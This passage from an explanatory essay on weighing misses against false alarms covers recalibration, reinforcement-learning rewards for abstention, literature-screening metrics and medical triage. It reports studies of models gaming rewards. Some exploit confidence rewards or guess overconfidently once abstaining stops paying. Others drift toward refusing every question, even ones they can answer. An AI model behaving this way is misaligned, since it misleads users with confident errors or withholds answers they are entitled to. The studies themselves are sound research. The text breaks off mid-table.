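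Neither these penalties nor the mathematics behind them is new. Selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer, has used such penalties for decades. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call the cut-off "Chow's threshold", after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Many school exams have also deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite Chow and call penalties the classic approach.

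They claim to add two things. The first is stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The second is rewriting the main benchmarks this way, because developers give much less attention to separate tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, a model scores well only if it happens to be as cautious as the examiner wanted, but stating it lets the same model guess on one test and hold back on another.

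With open rubrics, the answer-twice technique improved the scores of all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. The improvement at a penalty of 0 really comes from a different technique. Abstaining gains nothing there, so the researchers used a prompt that picked the better of the two answers.

The models still answered too readily. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so questions without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use.

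### Thresholds and weighted training

The effect of tuning a threshold is the easiest to demonstrate because the model stays the same. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes models built to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. At the default threshold of 50%, the standard model caught 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones. With the threshold at the prevalence of about 19%, it caught roughly seven in ten malignant tumours and cleared roughly three in four benign ones.

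Weighted training goes further and changes the probabilities. When true cases are rare, developers often make each one count several times in the training loss, so that the model catches more of them. Suppose the loss is log loss and each true case counts w times. If a share p of some group of similar cases are true, and the model gives them all the probability q, the average loss is

−w × p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

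This is lowest when

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

The left side is the model's predicted odds, and p/(1 − p) is the true odds, so the weight multiplies the odds by w. At a prevalence of 1%, full rebalancing uses w = 99 to give the two kinds of case equal total weight. A case with a 5% risk has true odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 99 gives predicted odds of about 5.2 to 1, or a predicted risk of 84%.

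Whether such a model flags too many cases depends on the deployer's cost ratio. With a threshold of 50%, it flags every case whose true risk is above 1%, which is right for a ratio of 99:1. But the figure of 84% is overconfident whatever the ratio. Such inflated figures can also lead a later user to count the costs twice. Someone with a ratio of 10:1 who applies the usual threshold of 9.1% to them will flag every case with a true risk above about 0.1%, as if a miss were 990 times as bad as a false alarm. The right threshold for that person on the inflated scale is 91%.

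Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested resampling, which changes the odds in the same way as weighting. They equalised the two kinds of case by discarding harmless cases, by duplicating true ones, or by SMOTE, a method that creates artificial true cases by interpolating between real ones. They then simulated data at three levels of prevalence and measured how far the stated odds had to come down to match reality. Their medians, converted from logarithms, agree well with the formula:

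| Prevalence | Inflation of the odds expected from the formula | Inflation found in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 90 times or more |
| 10% | 9 times | 8 times or more |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 2 times or more |

Resampling inflated the predicted risks without improving ranking. In the ovarian study, AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling, and lowering the ordinary model's threshold gave about the same balance between misses and false alarms as resampling did. The resampled models overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold. For doctors who would refer a woman at a predicted risk of 30% or more, using the resampled models was worse than referring nobody.

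Later work has mostly confirmed this. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None of the three resampling methods systematically improved AUC, and all three made the Brier score worse, by 0.029 to 0.080.

Studies agree less about how easily developers can repair the damage. In the 2022 simulations, re-estimating a single number, the model's intercept, on the original data removed the average overstatement in nearly every scenario. Carriero and colleagues' simulations, as summarised by Andersen and colleagues, covered a wider range of algorithms, and standard recalibration did not fully fix the problem. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets and reports that one recalibration step removed the damage, cutting calibration error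 by up to 66% with almost no loss of AUC. Dividing the odds by the known weight repaired the damage from undersampling but not from SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes what the true cases look like.

So the model can often be repaired, but someone has to notice the problem first. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports a search of 76 papers on SMOTE, none of which used the Brier score, calibration error or calibration plots to evaluate a method. A developer who reports only recall and F1 cannot see from those scores that a predicted probability of 84% corresponds to an actual probability of 5%.

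### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly. The model produces answers, a program grades them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The evidence for a causal effect is best here, because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two reward schemes on two small language models. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response abstains and the rest are wrong, the binary reward gives them all −1, so the model doesn't learn from that group to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly.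 Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the average and is reinforced.

For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks and without access to retrieved documents, the results were:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

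The binary reward ranks first on accuracy and the three-way reward ranks last. The binary reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but wrong answers also rose by 10.2 points because the model stopped abstaining. *KARL* (2026) also reports that binary rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard training could reduce models' refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the refusal behaviour with little loss of accuracy.

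The tendency also carries over to tasks outside the training data. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a binary reward on questions that require combining several passages. Training barely changed the model's accuracy on six other datasets but raised its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, from 0.40 to 0.46. On the training task, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, so testing only on that task would have missed the worse calibration elsewhere.

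The three-way reward also sets a cost ratio, because it penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a correct one. *TIAR* (2026) points out that scores of +1, 0 and −1 make answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, whatever the subject. That threshold may suit trivia, but it is low for questions about drug doses.

Models do not always learn the policy that the reward most favors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives full marks both for a correct answer and for expressing uncertainty. The safest policy is therefore to express uncertainty every time, but Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before training, did so on 55.2% of the questions in one benchmark and 27.5% in another. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that keeping the correct answers and dropping the doubtful ones was the smallest change that earned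 a high reward.

Che and colleagues show that training with penalties for errors can also overshoot, so that the model drifts towards refusing every question, including those it can still answer correctly. One of the conditions for this is that answering every question would lose points on average. Pressure to refuse the hard questions also affects the easy ones, and the usual safeguard against drifting from the original model weakens as refusals become near-certain, so nothing reverses the drift. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. They proved this for simplified models and reproduced it in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where it took fewer than ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered.

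They also found that a common training method, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, can override the designer's cost ratio. Once the model rarely answers, a group contains at most one answer, and the division cancels out the size of the penalty. A designer who sets a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer wants the model to answer only when it is more than 82% confident, but training then pushes it towards answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

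Both research groups suggest training the model to report its confidence and scoring that confidence. Damani and colleagues added a Brier score to the binary reward. Accuracy on the training task was almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% with the binary reward alone, while calibration error fell to 0.03. With log loss instead of the Brier score, a model can gain by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some confidence rewards in broadly this way on practical datasets.

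### Prompts

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still try several prompts and keep the one that scores best. The evidence on this is thinner and concerns handwritten prompts. The clearest figures come from Kalai and colleagues, who told GPT-5-mini that only fully correct answers would receive credit. Its abstention rate on SimpleQA questions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, or almost ten additional wrong answers for each additional correct one.

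That prompt raises accuracy by 5.8 points, so a team searching for the most accurate prompt would keep it. Whether the model would keep guessing in use depends on whether the instruction stays in the prompt. A prompt is much easier to change than trained weights, although a deployer who buys a finished product may never see the prompt. The section on telling a model the costs discusses how reliably models respond to stated costs.

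### Leanings with no metric behind them

None of this means that a system that flags too much must have learned to do so from a recall-weighted metric. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small language model to look for four kinds of vulnerability in 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. They then reviewed 250 passages by hand and used the errors they found to correct the totals:

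| Share of incidents with some evidence | Model's output | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The model treated hospital visits as signs of mental illness and hotel stays as signs of homelessness. Nobody had tuned it for recall or chosen a metric that penalised misses more than false alarms, but several other choices had a similar effect. The prompt told the model that a single direct statement was enough for the strongest rating, and each incident received the highest rating given to any part of its log. In addition, 8,000 of the 10,000 training examples contained evidence of a vulnerability, a far higher share than in the logs. Rebalancing the data this way should by itself make the model more likely to flag a vulnerability.

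Language models that grade other models' work tend to accept too much of it, a bias that is harder to classify. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Accepting invalid feedback counts as over-inclusion if the task is to find valid feedback, but as a miss if the task is to catch invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for one that accepted everything. Scoring judges on accuracy would therefore not discourage this bias.

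Other models lean the opposite way. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models whether intensive-care patients had particular diseases. The models' accuracy was 30 to 50 percentage points higher for patients without the disease than for patients with it. GPT-4o correctly identified 50% of patients with the disease and 85% of those without it. If these models had a general tendency to avoid missing illness, it should have appeared in a diagnostic test. However, the researchers chose pairs of patients to be misleading, which may explain part of the gap.

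A model's default tendency can come from its training data, its prompt, the rules for combining its outputs, the difficulty of the cases, or several of these together. To attribute it to a metric, researchers need to change the metric and hold the rest fixed, as Wei and colleagues did with their two rewards. Such experiments support the claim that rewards and reweighting change how models fail, but they do not show how much of any commercial system's behaviour comes from the metrics its developers used.

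### Moving the threshold afterwards

A deployer who dislikes a system's balance of errors can often move the threshold. This is a good answer to much of the argument when the system outputs a usable score. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reproduced the effect of resampling by moving only the threshold, and moving it the other way has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold also helps with some language models. Yu and colleagues found that the models' confidence still carried information about who was sick, and that lowering the threshold from 50% to between 43% and 48% raised recall by 10 to 15 points. GPT-4o's recall rose from 52% to 65%.

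Setting a threshold on confidence works less well when a language model gives only a verdict, or a verdict with a confidence that means little. After binary-reward training, the confidence stated by Damani and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.50 for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. That is no better than chance, so no threshold on it can help. The AUC was only 0.54 before training, so the reward was not the only cause. The probabilities that the trained model assigned to the words of its answers were more informative, with an AUC of 0.72. However, that fell to 0.60 on unfamiliar tasks, and a deployer can use those probabilities only if the supplier provides them.

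Deployers can also build a score by counting votes across several verdicts. Jain and colleagues tried this with their 14 judges. A simple majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four judges could veto an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto rule still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

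Human review is the remaining way to correct a model's lean toward one kind of error. In the police study, Relins and Birks used it to get defensible estimates of how common each vulnerability was, but this took a good deal of expert reading and left wide margins of error. The corrected figure for mental ill health could be anywhere from 19.4% to 26.7%. The corrections apply only to the totals. The researchers describe the model's errors on single incidents as frequent and unpredictable, so an officer would still have to read the log before relying on a flag.

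## Recall-first screening of documents

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, such as whether a treatment works, and draws its conclusion from all of it. Reviewers begin with a deliberately broad database search, which can return thousands of records, most of them irrelevant. They read every title and abstract and discard the records that are clearly off topic. Then they obtain the full text of the remaining papers and decide which belong in the review.

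This procedure makes discarding a relevant abstract much worse than keeping an irrelevant one. If a screener keeps an irrelevant abstract, someone later spends a few minutes opening the paper and rejecting it. If a screener discards a relevant abstract, nobody looks at that study again, and the review may reach a wrong conclusion without any sign that something is missing. A lot can depend on that conclusion. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) mentions studies of passive smoking and trans fats among the syntheses that have shaped guidance affecting millions of people.

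Few reviewers put a number on how much worse it is to miss a study than to read an irrelevant abstract, but we can infer a minimum from how they screen. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews in which an average of 2.94% of the retrieved records ended up in the review. At that rate, people who read everything go through about 33 irrelevant records for each one they keep, which is worth doing only if missing a study is at least 33 times as bad as reading an irrelevant abstract.

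### The 95% target and work saved over sampling

Software can save reading only if reviewers leave some records unread, and then they may miss something. A common compromise is to require 95% recall and compare systems by how much reading they save at that level. The standard measure is work saved over sampling (WSS), for which Kataoka and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Cohen and colleagues. Reviewers read the records in the order in which the system ranks them and stop once they have found 95% of the relevant ones. If U of the N records are then still unread,

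WSS@95 = U/N − 0.05

The 0.05 is there because someone reading the records in random order would also expect to leave 5% of them unread after finding 95% of the relevant ones.

Kataoka and colleagues tested a language model on five sets of records from reviews about sepsis. The largest had 5,628 records, 113 of them relevant, and the model's WSS@95 was 51.3%. Reviewers following its ranking could therefore have stopped after about 2,460 records, leaving 56.3% unread, and found 108 of the 113 relevant ones. In the easiest set, with 2,253 records, the score was 89.3%, and reviewers would have had to read about 130 records to reach the same recall.

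The score is 95% minus the share of records that reviewers read. At any other recall, the same calculation gives recall minus the share read, which equals Youden's J times the share of records that are irrelevant. On a given set of records, the calculation therefore ranks systems in the same order as balanced accuracy and implies the same cost ratio, about 49:1 in the largest sepsis set.

WSS@95 also assumes that reviewers know when they have reached 95% recall. This can be known in a test on a finished review, but in a live review nobody knows how many relevant records there are. The tool that Kataoka and colleagues built lets reviewers stop either after a set number of irrelevant records in a row or when a statistical test indicates that recall has probably reached the target.

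### "When in doubt, include"

Developers who use a language model can also write the convention into the prompt. Kataoka and colleagues built a free browser extension that tells the model "when in doubt, include". They chose the model's settings by F-beta with β set to 7. At their best score of 94.6%, this implies that missing a relevant record counts about 52 times as much as keeping an irrelevant one. On the five sepsis sets, the model missed four of 259 relevant records. Between 85% and 98% of the records it kept were irrelevant, but it still discarded 49% to 88% of each set.

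The instruction doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and models respond to it differently. On another set of 1,993 records, 280 of them relevant, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had 96.1% recall and 53.4% precision. With the same prompt, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash had 88.9% recall and 72.2% precision. The newer model missed about 20 more relevant records and kept about 139 fewer irrelevant ones. The older model is therefore better if a miss is worse than about seven false alarms.

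Kataoka and colleagues found a similar shift towards exclusion in other recent models, though only on this dataset. Lowering the newer model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raised its recall to 97.5% but cut its precision to 38.9%. They did not test the prompt without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

### Legal document review

Lawyers do similar work in litigation, when one side has to search its files for relevant documents and hand them over, but they accept lower recall. US federal rules limit these searches to what is proportional to the needs of the case, so the cost of searching is explicitly weighed against the value of finding another document. In January 2018, the federal court in Chicago adopted a search protocol for *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case. Under the protocol, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate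 review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate.

The difference probably has more to do with the purpose of the search than with the documents. A lawsuit can often be decided without every relevant email, especially when many repeat one another, and the side that pays for the search is helping its opponent. False alarms can also do harm if they give the other side confidential material.

### How many studies human screeners miss

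A single human screener may not reach a target of 95%. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and language models on a scoping review of what gaze means in social interaction. Scoping reviews map a broad field, so their criteria take more interpretation than most. The lead reviewer, a team of four assistants who divided the work, and seven language-model runs all screened the same 1,131 records, 316 of which were eligible.

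| Who screened | Records kept | Eligible records found |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer, team, and two GPT-5.4 runs (each) | 42–45% | 82–83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4, given all the records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Lead reviewer or team | 57.2% | 98.1% |
| Lead reviewer or GPT-5.4 | 57.3% | 97.2% |

The last two rows keep a record if either screener kept it.

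Keeping more records did not reliably turn up more eligible ones. Gemini 3 kept about 240 more records than the lead reviewer but found 18 fewer eligible ones, so it did worse however missed records are weighed against unnecessary ones. Adding a second human screener was a much better use of the extra reading, because the two people missed different studies. Even two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions disagreed on 29 eligible records.

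All these recall figures are probably too high. The researchers obtained full texts only for records that at least one of four screeners (the lead reviewer, the team and two of the model runs) had kept, so a study that all four missed isn't counted as a miss. The lead reviewer also made the final eligibility decisions alone and may have favoured their own earlier choices.

### What 29 evaluations measured

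Researchers who test language models for screening often use metrics that don't fit the convention. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, examined 29 papers reporting such tests, drawn from two published reviews and their own informal searches. Of these, 22 reported recall, but 17 reported accuracy. Only seven gave the full four-cell table of results, and without it readers cannot easily apply their own cost ratio. Five papers claimed to measure work saved, but none of them counted the cost of a missed study.

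Ten of the papers said that misses matter more than false alarms, or at least that recall matters most. Four of them quantified this, in very different ways. One weighted misses 30 times as heavily as false alarms, another required at least 95% recall, a third used F2, and a fourth proposed 95% recall with about 50% precision. The other six didn't suggest a way to measure it.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the same mismatch in *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review*. They judged their method mainly by F1, which rose from 0.552 to 0.563 when a stronger model rechecked the doubtful records. At that level, F1 implies that missing a relevant study is only about 2.6 times as bad as including an irrelevant one, although they too warn that missed studies make human review necessary.

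Accuracy can rank a model that finds no relevant papers above one that finds some. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark of 18 language models by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, in which one of the reviews had 172 relevant papers among about 4,500. The small open model gemma:7b rejected every paper it classified and had an accuracy of 96.17%. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the 172 relevant papers but had an accuracy of only 91.80%. Accuracy similarly ranked never forecasting a tornado above Finley's forecasts.

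The benchmark also left out papers that a model failed to classify. Madeyski and colleagues would count these as kept, because in a real review a person would have to read them.

### Weighting the Matthews correlation coefficient

Madeyski and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which only three of the 29 papers had used. It is the ordinary correlation between the system's decisions and the correct ones, with "keep" coded as 1 and "discard" as 0. With TN for the number of true negatives,

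MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect system scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores about 0. For a system that discards everything, like gemma:7b, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms leaves MCC unchanged, so it does not account for which is worse. Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Llama model both scored 0.29 on the review with 172 relevant papers, although the larger model found only 47 of them. Madeyski and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version, WMCC, which multiplies TP and FN by a weight w before applying the formula, as if each relevant paper appeared w times. With w set to 10, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.48 and the larger model scores 0.40.

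Their main test uses data from *SESR-Eval* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2025), which ran nine language models on 34,528 papers from 24 software-engineering reviews. The largest review had 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant. On that review, accuracy, MCC and weighted MCC each ranked a different model first. The last column below adds up the errors directly, counting one miss as ten false alarms.

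| Model | Ranked first by | Evidence lost | Irrelevant papers kept | Cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accuracy | 63.3% | 213 | 3,473 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | MCC | 43.9% | 331 | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | Weighted MCC | 5.8% | 1,743 | 2,043 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Recall, if Ministral 8B is left out | 1.9% | 7,598 | 7,698 |
| Ministral 8B | Recall | 0% | 9,180 | 9,180 |

Ministral 8B found all the evidence by keeping every paper, and GPT-4.1 nano kept nearly every paper. Weighted MCC ranks GPT-4.1 nano well below GPT-4o, so the measure does not reward recall alone.

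Two of the 24 reviews contained only relevant papers, so MCC is undefined for them. In the other 22, MCC and weighted MCC ranked different models first 12 times, and each time the model ranked first by weighted MCC had the higher recall.

### Where the weight of 10 comes from

Madeyski and colleagues suggest a weight of 10 when nobody has a better figure, though they say they "have no independent rationale for this value". They support it with a sensitivity analysis of the 12 reviews where the best model at a weight of 10 differed from the best model on ordinary MCC. For each review, they varied the weight from 1 to 100 and noted where the first model overtook the second. The median crossover weight was about 2.7 and the highest was 6.4, so they call 10 a conservative default.

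The analysis shows that the preference for high-recall models does not depend on a weight of exactly 10. But weights of 8 or 30 would pass the same test, so it can't establish that missing a study is ten times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one. The 10:1 ratio is itself a convention, and a low one by the field's own habits. In the review of 9,695 papers, discarding everything unread would give a weighted error of 5,150 at that ratio, compared with 9,180 for reading everything, yet no reviewer would discard everything.

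That comparison treats losing the last study as no worse than losing the first, even though a review with no studies is useless. Some misses may also do less harm than they seem to. Missing a badly flawed study matters less than missing a rigorous one. In two other software-engineering reviews, ChatGPT-4 wrongly discarded 16 and 35 papers at the abstract stage, but only 2 and 4 of them, respectively, still counted as lost evidence after full-text screening.

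The weight also doesn't quite measure how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. By my count, GPT-4o keeps 196 more relevant papers than GPT-4.1 mini and 1,412 more irrelevant ones, so it is better only if a miss is worse than about 7.2 false alarms. Weighted MCC ranks it first once the weight reaches about 3.3. Someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm would therefore choose GPT-4o using weighted MCC, but GPT-4.1 mini using a weighted sum of the errors.

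The error can go the other way when relevant papers are common. Madeyski and colleagues describe a set of 134 papers, 64 of them relevant, which ChatGPT-4 screened at a looser and a stricter cut-off. If missing a relevant paper counts ten times as much as including an irrelevant one, the weighted error total is 175 for the looser cut-off and 177 for the stricter one. Yet weighted MCC is much higher for the stricter cut-off, at 0.330 compared with 0.195. They see this as proper credit for saved work. The difference arises because the weighting makes the set behave like one with 640 relevant papers and 70 irrelevant ones, so mistakes about the irrelevant papers count heavily.

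A team that has a cost ratio in mind can avoid both problems by using expected cost. GPT-4o has the lowest expected cost of the five models in the table at any ratio from about 7:1 to 248:1. Above that, reading every document has the lowest expected cost.

### Adding a precision target

Huotala and colleagues set a different standard. They assume that a model screens papers first and a researcher then checks the ones it kept. They would consider the model useful if it had recall above 95% and precision of around 50%. None of the nine models achieved this on average across the reviews. The target was within reach in only one review, which contained only relevant papers.

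The target's recall requirement follows from the fear of missing studies, but its precision requirement is a poor guide to how much work a model saves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are relevant. A model with 95% recall and 10% precision fails the target, although it leaves people only 950 records to read. In one of Huotala and colleagues' own reviews, 153 of the 327 papers were relevant. A model that just met the target on that review would keep about 290 papers and save little reading.

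Zabaleta and Lin put recall first and then took the best precision they could get. They had 42,981 records for a review of how researchers automate reviews, and labelled 2,000 by hand. They then combined the votes of several language models in different ways and, among the voting rules with perfect recall on their test records, chose the most precise. They also report what less demanding rules would have achieved:

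| Recall | Precision | Reading saved | Irrelevant records kept for every 100 relevant ones in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45.0% | 94.3% | 116 |
| 98% | 41.1% | 93.7% | 140 |
| 100% | 27.5% | about 90% | 264 |

Raising recall from 95% to 98% adds about 8 false alarms for each extra study found. Raising it from 98% to 100% adds about 62 per study, so perfect recall makes sense only if missing a study is at least about 62 times as bad as a false alarm. Reviewers accept a ratio not far from that when they read everything by hand.

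The rule had perfect recall on the test records but missed some relevant ones among the remaining 40,981. It flagged 4,165 of these, and people reread all the flagged records and kept 1,767. A random sample of 500 records the rule discarded contained two relevant ones. If that rate is typical, the rule discarded about 150 relevant records and its recall was nearer 92%, although two misses are too few for a precise estimate. Only 52 of the 2,000 hand-labelled records were relevant, a small number for establishing perfect recall.

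### When extra flags are cheap

Over-inclusion does little harm when a person reads what the system keeps and the system still removes most of the pile. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a set of examples that was 38% relevant, then ran it on 8,277 records, only 34 of which were relevant. It flagged 31 of those 34, along with 1,123 irrelevant records. About 97% of its flags were wrong, yet a reviewer would have had 1,154 abstracts to read instead of 8,277. The three missed studies are a more serious fault than the false alarms, and Yamoah and colleagues also say they prefer false alarms to misses.

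This does not hold for GPT-4.1 nano. It kept 8,103 of the 9,695 papers in the software-engineering review, which saved only 16% of the reading, and still excluded ten relevant papers.

The time lost to a false alarm also depends on how people check it. The lead reviewer in Figalová and colleagues' study took about one minute per abstract, while *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses an estimate of four minutes per full text. At those speeds, someone would need about 30 hours to remove GPT-4o's 1,743 irrelevant papers by rereading the abstracts, or about 116 hours by reading every full text.

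The epidemiology study also shows a system in this field that leans towards missing evidence. It tests AgentSLR, an automated procedure for reviewing research on dangerous pathogens such as Ebola, against the decisions of expert reviewers. The researchers used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, in three arrangements:

| Who screens | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model screens abstracts, then full texts | 0.81 | 0.77 |
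| People screen abstracts, model screens full texts | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Model screens all full texts directly | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Using the model for both stages lost 19% of the relevant papers, many of them at the abstract stage. Skipping that stage recovered some of them, but screening time rose from 4.16 to 9.55 hours, and the cost of converting the papers to text rose from about $37 to $303. A team choosing between these two fully automatic arrangements by macro F1 would pick the two-stage one, which loses more relevant papers. The differences are uncertain for individual pathogens because the confidence intervals mostly overlap.

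AgentSLR extracts data from the papers it keeps, so its false alarms can end up in the review's data as well as its reading list. Six epidemiologists checked samples of the output and judged 40% of the extracted disease-transmission models to be relevant, compared with 66% of the extracted parameters, such as incubation periods. They found most of the irrelevant items easy to spot. Without such a check, irrelevant figures could enter the review's estimates, and keeping an irrelevant paper could then distort the conclusion just as missing a relevant one does.

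## Sensitivity-first triage and medical alerts

A reviewer who keeps an irrelevant abstract loses about a minute, but a false alarm in emergency medicine can take up an ambulance, a bed or a doctor's attention while someone else waits for it. Emergency clinicians still treat a miss as much worse, because a patient whose emergency goes unrecognised may die.

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower urgency level than their condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a higher one. On a two-level scale, these are misses and false alarms. Most triage scales have four or five levels, so the terms also cover milder mistakes, such as telling someone who could safely stay at home to see a doctor in the next few weeks. Some studies report under-triage as a share of emergencies and others as a share of all patients, so their percentages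 aren't directly comparable.

### The trauma targets

When an ambulance crew in the United States picks up an injured person, it must choose between a specialised trauma centre and an ordinary hospital. *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules an expert panel of the American College of Surgeons recommends for this choice. It defines under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients who go to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage as the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries who go to a trauma centre unnecessarily. Trauma systems aim for at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage.

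The field regards over-triage, which wastes scarce resources, as a smaller harm than the deaths that under-triage can cause. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults who went to a top-level trauma centre had 20% lower mortality in hospital and 25% lower mortality after a year. The argument is weaker for older adults because some studies find that trauma centres reduce their mortality and others find no effect. The panel believes seriously injured older people should go to trauma centres until the evidence is clearer.

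The two targets require at least 95% recall and allow a false-positive rate of up to 35%. Dividing one by the other does not give a cost ratio, because the number of unnecessary journeys per serious injury caught depends on how common serious injuries are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people are seriously hurt. A crew that exactly meets both targets takes 95 of them to a trauma centre, along with 315 people who did not need it, or 3.3 unnecessary journeys per serious injury caught. If only 20 of the 1,000 are seriously hurt, the same targets allow 343 unnecessary journeys for 19 serious injuries caught, or 18 per injury.

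In practice, crews meet the lenient target for over-triage but miss the strict one for under-triage. A systematic review that the panel used found over-triage of 12% to 31% and under-triage of 14% to 34%. Some research finds under-triage as high as 51% among children, and half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. The convention therefore reflects which mistake the field considers worse, but it is a poor guide to which mistake crews make.

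According to the American College of Surgeons' *2021 Field Triage Guidelines* (2022), the guideline's revisions in the 1990s rested on expert consensus, and a review of the evidence first guided the work in 2006. For the 2011 edition, a new warning sign could be added only if at least one in five patients who showed it were seriously injured (a precision of at least 20%). By the threshold rule, this requirement treats a missed serious injury as at least four times as bad as an unnecessary journey.

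The 2021 panel dropped this test because precision varies with prevalence, which makes studies hard to compare. It looked instead at AUC and the positive likelihood ratio. This ratio, recall divided by the false-positive rate, is the number by which a warning sign multiplies the odds of serious injury. A sign with a ratio of 4 raises a 1% risk to about 4% and a 20% risk to 50%. That makes the ratio a better summary of the sign, but unlike the dropped test, it includes no judgement about how many unnecessary journeys are worth making to catch one serious injury.

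### ChatGPT Health and its two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the part of its chatbot that handles health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). ChatGPT Health gives advice to patients with no clinician in between.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. They came from 30 clinical scenarios, each written once with objective data such as laboratory results and once without. The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone played down the symptoms. That made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses. Three physicians had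 decided how urgent each case was. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and these gave the following results:

| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
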